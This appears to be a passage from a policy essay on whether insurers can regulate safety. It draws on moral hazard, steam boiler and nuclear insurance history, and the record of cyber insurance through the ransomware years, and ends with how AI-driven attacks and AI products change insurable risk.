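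If five developers share the other $19.5 billion equally, each owes $3.9 billion. The careless developer then stands to lose $4.4 billion in all, so the tests save it $22 million and are just worth running. An industry layer can therefore preserve most of the incentive if it is large and the developers can pay. A government could also charge for its guarantee, and charge careless developers more, but it would then have to price the risk that private insurers found too hard to price.

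## Whether insurance reduces harm or encourages carelessness

A government guarantee can give a developer less reason to test its products, and ordinary liability insurance can have the same effect.

Suppose the firm that makes oven controllers can test its updates on real ovens for $30,000 a year, and the tests cut the annual chance of a $1 million fire claim from 6% to 2%. Without insurance, the firm spends $30,000 to avoid expected losses of $40,000, so it runs the tests. If it buys full cover at a fixed price, it would still pay for the tests, but the insurer would get the $40,000 benefit. A firm that looks only at its own costs would then stop testing, an example of moral hazard, and a fire claim would become three times as likely.

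Insurers have several tools for keeping their customers careful:

| Tool | Example |
|---|---|
| Deductible | The oven firm pays the first $50,000 of any claim |
| Risk-rated premium | Car insurers often take 20% off for an anti-theft transmitter |
| Condition of cover | The customer must limit the damage after an accident or lose its cover |
| Inspection | Pollution insurers send engineers to look at landfills |
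| Refusal | The insurer turns a customer away, or rejects a claim because the customer lied on the application |
| Research | American car insurers fund crash tests |
| Lobbying for rules | American car insurers pressed for compulsory airbags |

These tools differ a lot in strength. With a $50,000 deductible, testing saves the oven firm only 4% of $50,000, or $2,000 a year. The deductible would have to be at least $750,000 to make the tests worthwhile, and the firm would then bear most of the loss it wanted to insure. A risk-rated premium works better. If the insurer charges $40,000 less to customers who test, the firm will test and still have full cover. But the insurer has to check that the firm does the tests, which is one reason for inspections.

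### Can insurers regulate safety?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can both limit moral hazard and regulate safety, sometimes better than the government does. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that this view is too optimistic.

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can learn more about a firm's risks than regulators or courts do. Government agencies often inspect only a small sample of an industry, and courts learn only what the two sides tell them, while a product liability insurer asks each manufacturer about its designs, quality controls, parts and sales. In a condensed version of the paper published by the Cato Institute, they add that a discount, unlike a rule, lets each firm decide whether a precaution is worth the cost. Suppose a precaution would reduce a firm's expected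 claims by $5,000, and the insurer offers $5,000 off the premium. A firm that can take the precaution for $3,000 will do so, and one that would have to spend $8,000 won't. A rule requiring every firm to take it would make the second firm spend $3,000 more than the precaution saves.

Insurance works well at reducing harm when claims are frequent and similar, as with injuries at work. The Cato Institute version cites some direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers based each employer's premiums on that employer's own claims, especially at larger firms. Where claims are rare, insurers have less of an advantage, because they have seen few accidents and can't easily tell which precautions would have prevented them.

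Insurers also need a reason to prevent accidents. Once a customer has paid its premium, the insurer gains from every accident that doesn't happen, and if fewer accidents let it lower its prices, it will attract more customers. According to Trout, Abraham and Schwarcz object that competitors can take this gain away. Suppose an insurer spends $20,000 teaching a sawmill to prevent fires, and the mill's expected claims fall by $15,000 a year. The insurer gains $15,000 in the first year. At renewal, a rival that spent nothing can offer the mill a price based on its new, lower risk. The first insurer must then match that price or lose the customer, so it never recovers the other $5,000.

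Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer accidents, but that insurers as a group need risk to persist because they would have nothing to sell without it. That shared interest is probably real, but a single insurer can't do much about the total amount of risk, and it loses money if its own customers become careless.

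A more practical problem is that liability insurers lose money when claims are made, and they can reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout cites research on insurance against employees' lawsuits, which found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued and did much less to promote a healthy workplace. An insurer could similarly advise the oven firm to keep fewer records of failed tests. Trout considers this the worst way in which regulation by insurance can fail. Strict liability reduces the temptation, because a firm that must pay whether or not it was careless gains less from hiding its carelessness.

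The most important disagreement is over what to compare insurance with. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that insurers' precautions mostly undo harm that insurance itself would otherwise cause. If the oven firm stops testing when it buys a policy and starts again when the insurer offers a discount, the chance of a fire rises from 2% to 6%, then falls back to 2%. The discount reduces the risk, but the bakeries are no safer than if the firm had never bought insurance.

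Some of the evidence that insurance reduces harm only compares different kinds of insurance. Trout describes a study of American drivers who became 30% safer after they let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. This shows that insurance with monitoring can be better than insurance without it, but not that insured drivers are safer than they would be without insurance. Another study he cites found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful.

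### Trout's model

In a December 2025 paper, Trout tries to work out when insurance makes people safer. He works for AIUC, an AI insurer that would benefit if policymakers relied more on insurance, but he states that the company did not fund the research.

The model starts with the care firms would take if they bore the full cost of the harm they cause and judged the risks correctly. Real firms often take less, for reasons Trout calls distortions. Insurance adds moral hazard, which reduces care further, and the insurer's efforts to prevent losses, which increase it. The insurer's efforts minus moral hazard give the net regulatory effect, which can be negative. If firms already take the right amount of care, insurance can't improve on it, so the distortions limit how much of an improvement the net regulatory effect can be.

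One distortion is that some firms are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay the damages they might owe. Suppose the oven firm has only $400,000. A $1 million claim would cost it no more than that, so testing reduces its expected loss by just $16,000. The firm therefore doesn't spend $30,000 on tests, and the chance of a fire is 6% even without insurance. Now suppose the bakeries refuse to buy from the firm unless it has $1 million of cover, and an insurer with no expenses charges $60,000 without testing or $20,000 with it. Testing now saves the firm more than it costs, so the firm tests, and insurance has reduced the chance of a fire from 6% to 2%.

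The firm would not have bought this policy by choice, because tests and insurance together cost it $50,000 a year, while its expected loss with neither is $24,000. Firms in this position usually buy insurance only if someone requires it. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study, which Trout cites, examined such a requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas. Environmental damage fell substantially among small firms, which could otherwise have escaped their debts through bankruptcy, while most large firms operated as before. The model predicts this pattern, although part of the improvement may have come from small firms producing less.

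Firms that can pay for the harm they cause may still take too little care. Managers may expect to change jobs before a rare disaster happens, or expect the government to rescue the company if it does. Founders may be overconfident. A firm may also hesitate to pay for safety research that its competitors can copy. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare accidents that cost over $100 million and hurt people who are not the firm's customers. Customers can avoid a product with a bad reputation, which gives its maker a reason to be careful, but people who live near a chemical plant have no such influence over its owner.

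How much of the possible improvement insurers achieve depends on four conditions:

| | Insurers do more to prevent harm | Insurers do less |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Large firms with good records | Consumers and small businesses |
| Risk | Large losses, with clear and strict liability | Harm that appears decades later, deliberate crime, and fast-changing technology or law |
| Insurer | Specialists, and mutuals (insurers that their customers own) | General insurers |
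| Market | One insurer or a few | Many insurers competing on price |

Most of these conditions make preventing losses cheaper or more rewarding. Inspecting one large customer is cheaper than inspecting a thousand small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. A mutual passes its savings back to its customers, so they have a reason to cooperate. A sole insurer doesn't have to worry that a competitor will copy its research or win the business of a sawmill it has just made safer.

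However, a sole insurer may have a reason to oppose better safety standards. Where firms are liable only for negligence, courts often judge them by what others in their industry do. If one customer adopts a much safer method, courts may start to expect it of everyone, and the insurer's other customers will lose more cases. Trout therefore prefers to combine a concentrated insurance market with strict liability.

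The conditions can also conflict. The possibility of a huge loss gives an insurer a strong reason to inspect its customers, but an even stronger reason to exclude that loss from the policy. And if huge losses are rare, the insurer has few past claims from which to learn what to look for.

Trout's evidence on pollution fits his model fairly well. He finds that insurance seems to reduce catastrophic spills and leaks, but has a weak or even harmful effect on frequent, minor pollution. However, he does not estimate the size of these effects in his model, and acknowledges that the model needs more testing. Steam boilers and nuclear power stations are two of the most promising cases for testing it, because their insurers clearly worked hard to prevent accidents.

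### Steam boilers

In the 1850s, boilers in the United States exploded almost once every four days, according to Munich Re, which now owns the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. Most people regarded explosions as acts of God, and factory owners assumed they would lose a worker or two. Boiler safety therefore had a lot of room for improvement, in Trout's terms.

Hartford started selling boiler insurance in 1866 and had no American competitor for its first 17 years. It specialized in this one risk, and its business depended on inspection. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the industry's fiftieth anniversary in 1916, reports that boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspections. Between 1906 and 1915, inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects, such as corrosion, cracked plates and faulty safety valves, and judged about 184,000 of them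 (11%) to be dangerous.

The inspections almost certainly prevented some explosions, but it is hard to say how many. Some owners would have found the cracks themselves, and some cracked boilers would have lasted for years. Fitch states that inspection made loss ratios fall, but a loss ratio can also fall because an insurer raises its prices or turns away owners of old boilers. Owners who bought insurance may also have been more careful from the start. Comparing explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers of the same type and age would be much more informative, but Fitch gives no such figures. There were about 90 explosions a year in the 1850s, but that number doesn't help much unless we know how many boilers there were.

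Railway locomotives offer a rough comparison. Their boilers were mostly uninsured and exploded far too often. A few years before Fitch wrote, the federal railway regulator began requiring its approval for how railways designed, built and inspected these boilers. Fitch observed a noticeable drop in explosions within a year or two, so government rules seem to have made these boilers safer without much help from insurance.

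Boiler inspection also came before boiler insurance. In 1855, after a disastrous explosion, steam users in Manchester founded an association that inspected boilers but didn't pay for losses. According to Fitch, the first company to offer insurance with inspections followed in 1859. A factory owner could buy expert advice without buying insurance, but insurance gave the inspectors' employer a reason to be thorough, because the employer had to pay if they missed a crack.

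Much else improved over the same period. Boilermakers switched from iron to steel. An explosion in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, and the state soon created a board to write boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national boiler code in 1915, which many states turned into law. Today the insurer's work overlaps so much with legal regulation that the two are hard to separate. In North Carolina, for example, Hartford carries out the legally required inspections of the state's own boilers, according to the NC Office of State Fire Marshal.

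The boiler record is good evidence that regular expert inspection prevents explosions, but weaker evidence that insurance was needed to achieve this. Insurance probably did spread inspection to many factories before the law required it.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A pool of ordinary insurance companies covered the plant. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* distinguishes such pools, which combine the capacity of a country's insurers, from mutuals that the nuclear industry set up.

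The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, has many of the features Trout recommends. It insures only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers and inspects power stations regularly. Its premiums depend partly on a score from those inspections. These are recent practices, so they don't show how closely the pool monitored Three Mile Island before the accident.

The Three Mile Island accident doesn't by itself show that the insurance pool did a poor job. Nuclear insurers' premiums implied one accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. By 1979, America's reactors had together run for several hundred years, so one accident was roughly in line with that rate.

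The power companies responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants. In 1980 they also set up a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Hyde (2007), in *Nuclear Insurance Protection*, sent the federal nuclear regulator the policies that NEIL had sold to a power station in Texas. The main policy gives the insurer unusually strong powers:

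- It may inspect the plant at any reasonable time.
- If it finds a dangerous machine, it may ask the operator to take the machine out of service without delay.
- It may also demand the correction of failures in staff qualifications, operation or maintenance.
- If the operator refuses, it may immediately suspend cover for any accident that results.

NEIL's requirement that its customers belong to INPO is milder in Hyde's documents than its reputation suggests. The relevant clause cancels the policy automatically only if INPO suspends or ends the operator's membership and nobody tells the insurer within five business days. If the insurer hears in time, its board can decide whether to cancel with 60 days' notice.

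The members of the mutual also have a reason to watch one another, because a careless operator can cost every other member money. The Texas plant paid a premium of $1,963,000 for its main policy, and NEIL could demand up to ten times that amount, or $19.63 million, on top of the premium if it ran short of money after an accident anywhere. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary* reports that the mutual has never used this power.

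American reactors had far fewer serious problems in the decades after Three Mile Island, but the mutual does not deserve all the credit. INPO began its inspections at about the same time. The federal regulator demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans, and stationed more inspectors at the plants. From the 1990s, many plants also began selling electricity in competitive markets, where an unplanned shutdown could be very expensive.

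There is no group of uninsured plants to compare with the insured ones, because NEIL insures essentially all the property of America's nuclear power companies (Captive International, *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating*, 2019). NEIL's record can't be compared with the pool's either, because both insure the same plants. NEIL covers damage to the plants, while the pool still covers their liability to other people. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, treats the whole system as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies, which is probably the most accurate description.

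The mutual also had an easier task than a liability insurer. Even an insured power company has a strong reason not to destroy its own reactor, because it may lose years of income and its reputation. It has less reason to worry about harm to strangers once an insurer has agreed to pay for it. Even if the mutual greatly improved safety, the same methods might achieve less in liability insurance.

### When the product changes between visits

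The machines in both histories change slowly. A boiler corrodes and collects scale between visits, but an inspector who learned the job in 1906 would still have known what to look for in 1915. Reactor operators need the regulator's approval for many important changes. Even so, according to Hyde's documents, inspection reports are based on conditions at the time of the visit and may not identify every hazard.

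Suppose the oven firm sends out an update every month, and each one costs $2,500 to test. The insurer's inspector comes once a year, watches the firm test the latest update and approves the $40,000 discount. The firm can earn the whole discount by testing one update and skipping the other eleven. If each update contributes equally to the risk, the chance of a fire is about 5.7%, almost as high as with no testing. Insurance has then made a firm that would otherwise have tested every update much more dangerous, and it has made a judgment-proof firm hardly any safer.

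The insurer can fix this without visiting more often. The inspector could pick one of the past year's twelve updates at random, ask for its test results and withdraw the discount if there are none. Skipping a test would then save the firm $2,500 but cost it an average of about $3,300 (one-twelfth of the $40,000 discount), so the firm does best by testing every update. The same is true of weekly updates if the yearly cost of testing stays the same, because the cost of each test and the chance that the inspector will ask for it shrink in proportion. Checking conduct can therefore work even when a product changes often, provided that the firm can't forge its records.

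Changes to a product make it harder for the insurer to know which conduct to reward. Trout notes that large changes in technology make it difficult to predict which precautions will be worth their cost. The school-kitchen firm's insurer might have given a discount for checking that the purchasing assistant drafted orders correctly. After the June update, the assistant could also place orders, and a spending limit might have prevented more losses than another check of its drafts. If so, an insurer that kept the old discount would be rewarding the less useful precaution.

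This weakens Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument about information, which assumes that insurers can learn from past claims how to prevent future ones. It also gives insurers less reason to do safety research. The insurer that spent $20,000 on the sawmill needed 16 months of lower claims to get its money back. If the mill replaced its machines every year, the advice would be out of date before the insurer recovered its money, even if no competitor made the mill a better offer. Government regulators face the same difficulty, but insurers can rewrite their conditions at each renewal, which is usually faster than changing a law.

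The nuclear mutual can also respond between inspections. Its policy allows it to suspend cover when the regulator orders a reactor to shut down, whatever the mutual's own inspectors have found. An insurer of driverless cars could similarly suspend freeway cover on the day a regulator bars the cars from freeways. That would give the insured company a strong reason to obey, but if a car drove onto a freeway anyway and hit someone, there might be nobody able to pay the victim.

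## What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance is the closest existing test of whether insurers can reduce a fast-changing risk. Boilers and reactors change slowly, but computer criminals change their methods whenever a defence starts to work. Insurers have sold cyber insurance for more than 25 years, and for much of that time people expected it to make computers safer.

### From data breaches to a $16 billion market

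A few insurers began selling cover for internet risks in the late 1990s, but it took a law to make the market grow. In 2002 California became the first American state to require companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) begins its history of cyber insurance with that law. Customers who learned of a theft could sue, and the lawsuits were often a company's largest direct cost. In a 2015 survey, the average breach cost $1.07 million in legal bills, $990,000 in detection and investigation, and $170,000 in notifying customers. Insurers offered to pay these costs, and later added cover for ransomware, outages and regulators' investigations.

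In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to make the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked, give discounts to customers who adopted them, and update their security requirements at every renewal.

The cyber insurance market did grow. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects worldwide premiums of $16.4 billion in 2026 and $17.1 billion in 2027, up about 4%. According to S&P Global, Munich Re forecasts faster growth, from nearly $15 billion in 2025 to about $28 billion by 2030, which works out to about 13% a year.

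Prices have been falling, by about 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026 according to Swiss Re. The broker Marsh recorded a 4% fall in the third quarter of 2026, the thirteenth quarterly fall in a row, although American prices were flat (Hemenway 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*).

Most small firms don't have cyber insurance, so insurers' security requirements don't apply to them. Swiss Re estimates that 60–70% of large companies buy it, but only 10–20% of small and medium-sized ones and 5–10% of the very smallest.

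### The ransomware years

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand money to release them. These attacks surged in 2019 and 2020, and the average ransom paid in the United States rose by 300%, according to *Soft Market Meets Rising Threats* (West, 2026). The loss ratio of American cyber insurers rose from 44.6% in 2019 to 66.9% in 2020, with ransomware accounting for three quarters of claims, according to AM Best figures cited by the Geneva Association. Fitch, another rating agency, put the 2020 ratio at 72% for standalone cyber policies, Insurance Journal reported. Insurers could sustain such ratios in many other lines of business, but cyber insurers also need reserves for an event that hits thousands of customers at once.

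Cyber insurers raised prices steeply. Marsh's American customers paid 130% more in the fourth quarter of 2021 than a year earlier, according to ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Rates Continue to Rise, Doubling in Some Geographies*. West cites a survey of American brokers that found an average increase of 34.3% in the same quarter. Marsh has many large corporate customers, which may explain some of the difference.

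Insurers also reduced the cover they offered. *Ransoming the Insurance Industry* (Banham, 2023) describes $10 million limits falling by half, and policies that would pay only half of their limit for ransomware. Suppose a firm paid $100,000 in 2020 for $10 million of cover, and a year later paid $200,000 for a $5 million limit, of which only $2.5 million applied to ransomware. Its premium per dollar of ransomware cover would have risen from 1 cent to 8 cents.

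Customers also had to improve their security. Insurers would no longer quote a price to a firm without multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires proof of identity besides a password. They also wanted backups that attackers couldn't reach, training for employees, and software that monitors each computer for signs of a break-in.

By 2022 the loss ratio was back down to 44.6%. Higher prices alone could have caused this drop, which many people credited to the new demands. If losses stay the same and prices rise by 47%, a loss ratio of 65.5% falls to 44.6%.

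A rough estimate of the losses helps distinguish between the two explanations. The premiums and policy counts used for this table come from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. The loss ratios are AM Best's, as West reports them. Loss ratios use the premiums insurers earn during a year, which are roughly the average of that year's sales and the previous year's.

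| Year | Premiums sold | Loss ratio | Estimated losses | Losses per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.8 billion | 66.9% | $1.7 billion | $420 |
| 2021 | $4.8 billion | 65.5% | $2.5 billion | $660 |
| 2022 | $7.3 billion | 44.6% | $2.7 billion | $690 |
| 2023 | $7.2 billion | 41.6% | $3.0 billion | $690 |
| 2024 | $7.1 billion | 48.8% | $3.5 billion | $800 |

By this estimate, insurers' losses never fell, but they grew more slowly after 2021, and losses per policy hardly changed for two years. The new controls may have kept losses from climbing further. But the lower limits also reduced what insurers paid for each attack, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted some ransomware gangs in 2022. The fall in the loss ratio is much better evidence that insurers corrected their prices than that customers became safer.

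Ransom payments are a more encouraging sign. Among the American clients of the broker Aon, the average payment fell by 77% in 2024, even though the number of cyber claims nationwide rose by almost 40%. NAIC attributes the fall to better security controls and negotiation. Insurers' demand for backups probably helped, because a firm that can restore its files has less reason to pay. But police also disrupted some of the largest gangs that year, and Aon's clients may not be typical.

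### Whether the demands lasted

High prices attracted new insurers and capital, and by 2024 customers could shop around. West describes insurers competing by widening their cover. Some offered to restore a policy's full limit within the same year after a claim.

Some insurers competed by asking less of their customers. Ian Summerfield, who runs the cyber business of the British underwriting agency Pen, writes in *Cyber competition must not weaken underwriting discipline* that some insurers no longer require MFA. He adds that brokers have told him of insurers cutting back their questions so far that the answers are of little use. He has an interest in complaining about cheaper competitors, but his account fits the fall in prices. An interviewee in Insurance Business' *Why this soft market could be the most dangerous yet for cyber* partly disagrees, and doesn't see controls getting worse but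 thinks they are falling behind threats that use AI.

Both could be right. A firm that installed MFA in 2021 to get a quote is unlikely to remove it because insurers have stopped asking about it. Easier forms matter more for new customers and for the defences firms should adopt next. The hope in 2012 was that insurers would keep their requirements up to date. They seem to have raised the standard once, after heavy losses, and found it much harder to keep raising it while competing for customers.

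Reinsurers may be able to enforce security requirements that competing insurers can't. NAIC reports that insurers passed on 50–65% of cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022, and that the five largest reinsurers had about 62% of that market. If those five insisted on a control, most insurers would have to require it, and none would lose customers to a more lenient rival. But reinsurers compete as well. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes plentiful reinsurance on softening terms, although it reports that insurers have generally kept up their security requirements.

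### Four reasons for the disappointment

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers help companies pay for incidents and avoid liability, but do little to prevent incidents. They give four reasons.

Insurers lacked data because companies had to report thefts of personal data but could keep most other incidents secret, and usually did. The claims data insurers did collect soon went out of date because attackers changed their methods, which is why the ransomware wave surprised the industry. Congress did not pass a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure until 2022, twenty years after California's data breach law. Schwarcz and Wolff blame part of that delay on the belief that insurers would gather the data themselves.

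Insurers also assessed their customers badly. A firm could truthfully write on a questionnaire that it used multi-factor authentication, and forget that a few old accounts still needed only a password. Closer inspection would have annoyed customers, who could go to a competitor. So most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, and a firm that spent heavily on security might not get a lower premium.

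Even insurers willing to reward good security didn't know which defences to reward. Most insurers asked for firewalls, encryption and multi-factor authentication, but had little evidence of which mattered most. Their claims files often didn't record which defences the victim had.

Finally, insurers feared that one failure could cause many claims at once, since many customers rely on the same operating systems and cloud providers. They protected themselves with low limits and exclusions, which also gave them less reason to prevent losses. An insurer that can lose at most $5 million on a customer saves no more than that by preventing a $500 million loss. Limits can be too low even for the largest buyers. Large American companies buy about $120 million of cover on average, and Swiss Re counts about ten losses a year that would have exceeded this amount.

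Insurers have the best chance of addressing the second reason, because they can now scan customers' systems from outside. The fourth reason explains why they do little about catastrophes, but not why they would neglect ordinary ransomware, which costs them money every week.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, answers the pessimists in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). He agrees that crude premiums fail to reward precautions, but points out that they still rise with a firm's size and activity, so companies as a whole would pay more for doing more of something dangerous, even if the careful ones got no discount. He also cites cyber insurers' healthy loss ratios as evidence that such pricing is good enough overall. It is good enough to keep insurers solvent, but a loss ratio can be healthy at any level of harm if premiums are high enough.

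### How lawyers keep findings off the record

The claim that insurers limit liability more than risk rests partly on *Lessons Lost*, by Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023). They interviewed 69 people who handle cyber incidents: 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from insurers and brokers, and 5 others. They also collected the lists of approved investigators that 24 insurers advertised.

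Researchers found that a company with cyber insurance reports an incident by calling its insurer's hotline, which a law firm typically runs. The lawyers then direct the investigation and often hire the investigators. In an American lawsuit, the other side can demand a company's documents, but rules that protect legal advice may keep an investigator's findings confidential if the investigator works for a lawyer.

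Suppose attackers get into the oven-controller firm through a program it hadn't updated for eight months. If the investigator writes this down, it may become the best evidence the firm's customers have in court. If she mentions it only on the phone, the firm can still update the program, but its insurer may never learn how the attackers got in. The insurer then can't tell whether late updates cause a tenth of its claims or half of them.

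Most of those interviewed discouraged investigators from writing formal reports or putting recommended repairs in writing. Some lawyers edited reports to obscure the cause of an incident or what could have prevented it. Lawyers typically advised against giving written findings to regulators, or even to the insurer paying for the investigation.

This is good evidence of how lawyers work, because Woods and colleagues spoke to people at 70% of the law firms that appeared on more than two insurers' lists, and the lawyers had little to gain by inventing such habits. It doesn't show how many attacks better records would have prevented. Insurance may also have spread the practice rather than created it, since uninsured companies can hire lawyers for the same purpose. One participant thought the arrangement helped victims, because investigators and lawyers who already have contracts can start work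 at once.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, also attribute lawyers' dominant role partly to the promise of confidentiality. All three also worked on the interview study, so this isn't independent confirmation. But Trout, who is on the other side of the debate, accepts that insurers' lawyers have sometimes blocked learning in this way. He proposes a legal duty to disclose incidents, which would leave insurers and their customers with less to hide.

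### Do the controls prevent claims?

Insurers and brokers have compared customers' defences with the claims those customers made. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, matched security questionnaires from American and Canadian firms with its claims records. Firms that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were about six times less likely to have an incident. Firms that used MFA for all remote access, all administrators' accounts and all sensitive data were only 1.4 times less likely to have one.

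That is a small difference for the control insurers insisted on most. Microsoft looked at individual business accounts the same year and found that MFA cut the risk of a takeover by more than 99%. The results are compatible, because a criminal who can't take over an account may find another way into the company. MFA also protects a firm poorly if a few accounts lack it.

The insurer Coalition relied on scans instead of customers' answers. It reported in 2024 that businesses with a certain type of Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. Scans avoid wrong answers on a form, but all of these comparisons are still weakened by the fact that well-run firms tend to have both better defences and fewer incidents, for many reasons.

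To see how misleading this can be, suppose an insurer has 500 well-run customers, each with a 2% chance of a claim, and 500 badly run ones, each with a 6% chance. A new security product does nothing, but 400 of the well-run customers and 100 of the badly run ones buy it.

| | Well-run firms | Badly run firms | Expected claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the product | 400 | 100 | 14 | 2.8% |
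| Without it | 100 | 400 | 26 | 5.2% |

Firms without the useless product are almost twice as likely to make a claim. Marsh McLennan's result for MFA is smaller, so differences between firms could explain all of it. They are less likely to explain all of the sixfold result for hardening, because the gap between buyers and non-buyers can't be larger than the gap between the best and worst firms. Better management probably still explains some of it. Coalition's exposed devices may similarly be a sign that a firm neglects old equipment. Microsoft's effect is so large that it is hard to attribute to careful users choosing MFA.

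The bias can also make a useful control look ineffective, because firms often improve their defences after an attack, and the firms that criminals target most have the most reason to buy them.

Insurers could better test how their security requirements affect claims. When an insurer starts to require multi-factor authentication at renewal, customers who renew in January must install it months before those who renew in October. If the renewal month has little to do with how well a firm is run, comparing the two groups' claims from January to October gives a fair estimate of the requirement's effect.

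In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) credits cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication (MFA) standard, and expects something similar for AI. Insurers very likely sped up its adoption, because firms without MFA could be refused a quote. But Google also began turning on a second login step automatically for many users in 2021, and President Biden ordered federal agencies to adopt MFA in May of that year. Without a comparison with similar uninsured firms, it is hard to tell how much of the increase insurers caused.

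### Scanning and alerts during the policy

Insurers can now learn about a customer's weaknesses before renewal. When someone publishes a flaw in a popular program, an insurer can search the internet for customers who run that program and warn them the same day. The broker Lockton reports that insurers increasingly include scanning and automatic alerts in their policies. Trout sees this as the industry's answer to outdated questionnaires, though he gives no figures for how many claims it prevents.

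An alert helps only if the customer acts on it, so some insurers also reduce cover for customers who are slow to respond. Chubb, for example, has an endorsement that gives customers 45 days to install a published fix. After that, the customer bears a growing share of any loss that the unfixed flaw causes.

Scanning customers' systems from outside and warning them about flaws is probably the most useful practice cyber insurers have developed for products that keep changing. It deals with each new flaw as it appears and doesn't depend on the customer's memory. But because the scans are external, an insurer may warn customers about the flaws that are easiest to see rather than the most dangerous ones.

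### How AI changed the risk in 2026

A firm's cyber risk can rise even if the firm changes nothing, because attackers' tools improve. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, tracks how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after it becomes public. Its average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to 5 days in 2023. The trend began before the most capable AI models existed, so AI can't be the whole cause.

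A firm that always installs fixes 30 days after their release is exposed for two days per flaw if attackers start to exploit each flaw on day 28, but for 25 days if they start on day 5. Its answer on the insurer's questionnaire ("we install fixes within 30 days") is true in both cases. If attackers start on day 5, a customer that met Chubb's 45-day deadline could be exposed for 40 days without losing any cover.

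AI models are also finding more software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and warned that others would soon have similar tools. Vendors must write fixes, and customers must install them. S&P Global Ratings expects AI to make attacks cheaper, faster and easier for less skilled criminals, and notes that companies' own AI systems give attackers new targets.

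Some in the industry think defenders will gain more than attackers. Jim Williamson, head of the insurer Everest, argued in June that stories about Mythos concerned companies with no defences, and that criminals couldn't build such a model themselves (Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026)). He sees the same arms race as before, in which "the good guys are holding a lot more of the cards". S&P Global Ratings offers some support for this view, crediting AI-driven defences with limiting losses through faster detection and response.

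Williamson's point about building a model is the weaker one, because criminals only need access to one, and the publicly available GPT-5.5 had already roughly matched Mythos in tests of cyberattack ability. His point about defences is stronger, but not every firm has them. A bank with a large security team can use AI to find and fix its own flaws before criminals find them. A dentist with an old server may not install a fix for months, and probably has no cyber insurer to send a warning. AI could therefore help the average insured company while making many uninsured ones less safe.

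Claims data don't yet show whether AI is increasing cyber losses. Swiss Re reports that AI-related cyber claims are still limited. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) puts the US loss ratio at 53% in 2025, its first time above 50% since the ransomware surge. But falling prices raise the loss ratio even when attacks don't get worse. AM Best also found that third-party claims rose by about 30%. These take longer to settle, so the final cost of recent policies may be higher than it now appears.

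Insurers have responded cautiously. Hemenway reports that underwriters are examining AI-related cyber risks more closely, and Lockton describes new endorsements that explicitly cover AI-related cyber events. Until recently, though, prices were falling. Christopher Graham of AM Best told Reinsurance News that the ransomware surge had raised prices immediately, but this time prices were falling faster even as the loss ratio rose.

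The price of cyber insurance depended heavily on how much capital insurers had available, so a firm that judged the threat of hacking by its premium would have concluded that the threat was falling. S&P Global Ratings thinks gradual price increases are more likely, but it also describes a scenario in which insurers charge too little for another year or two and then have to raise prices sharply, as in 2021. In that case, customers would again face strict new demands only after the losses had happened.

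### How AI differs from cyber

AI should in some ways be easier to insure than cyber risk. Most cyber losses begin with someone trying to get around defences, while many AI losses are accidents. If a model misreads product codes and its owner adds a check, nobody is looking for a way around that check. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that this could in theory make AI losses more predictable, but they think AI is changing too fast for it to help much outside narrow, well-established uses.

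AI models are also easier to test than company networks, because many customers share one model, while every company's network is different. Trout points out that testers can cheaply attack a working AI system and see what happens, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. The provider can also correct a fault for all its customers at once, instead of waiting for each to install a fix.

AI is harder in other ways. By 2021 experts broadly agreed on a few basic computer defences, and insurers only had to insist on them. Experts agree much less on how to make an AI agent safe, beyond general advice to test it and keep a person involved. Most cyber cover is now in separate policies, which lets a single team of underwriters see all the claims. Schwarcz and Wolff note that AI losses are spread over many kinds of insurance, so the liability team and the cyber team may each see only a few.

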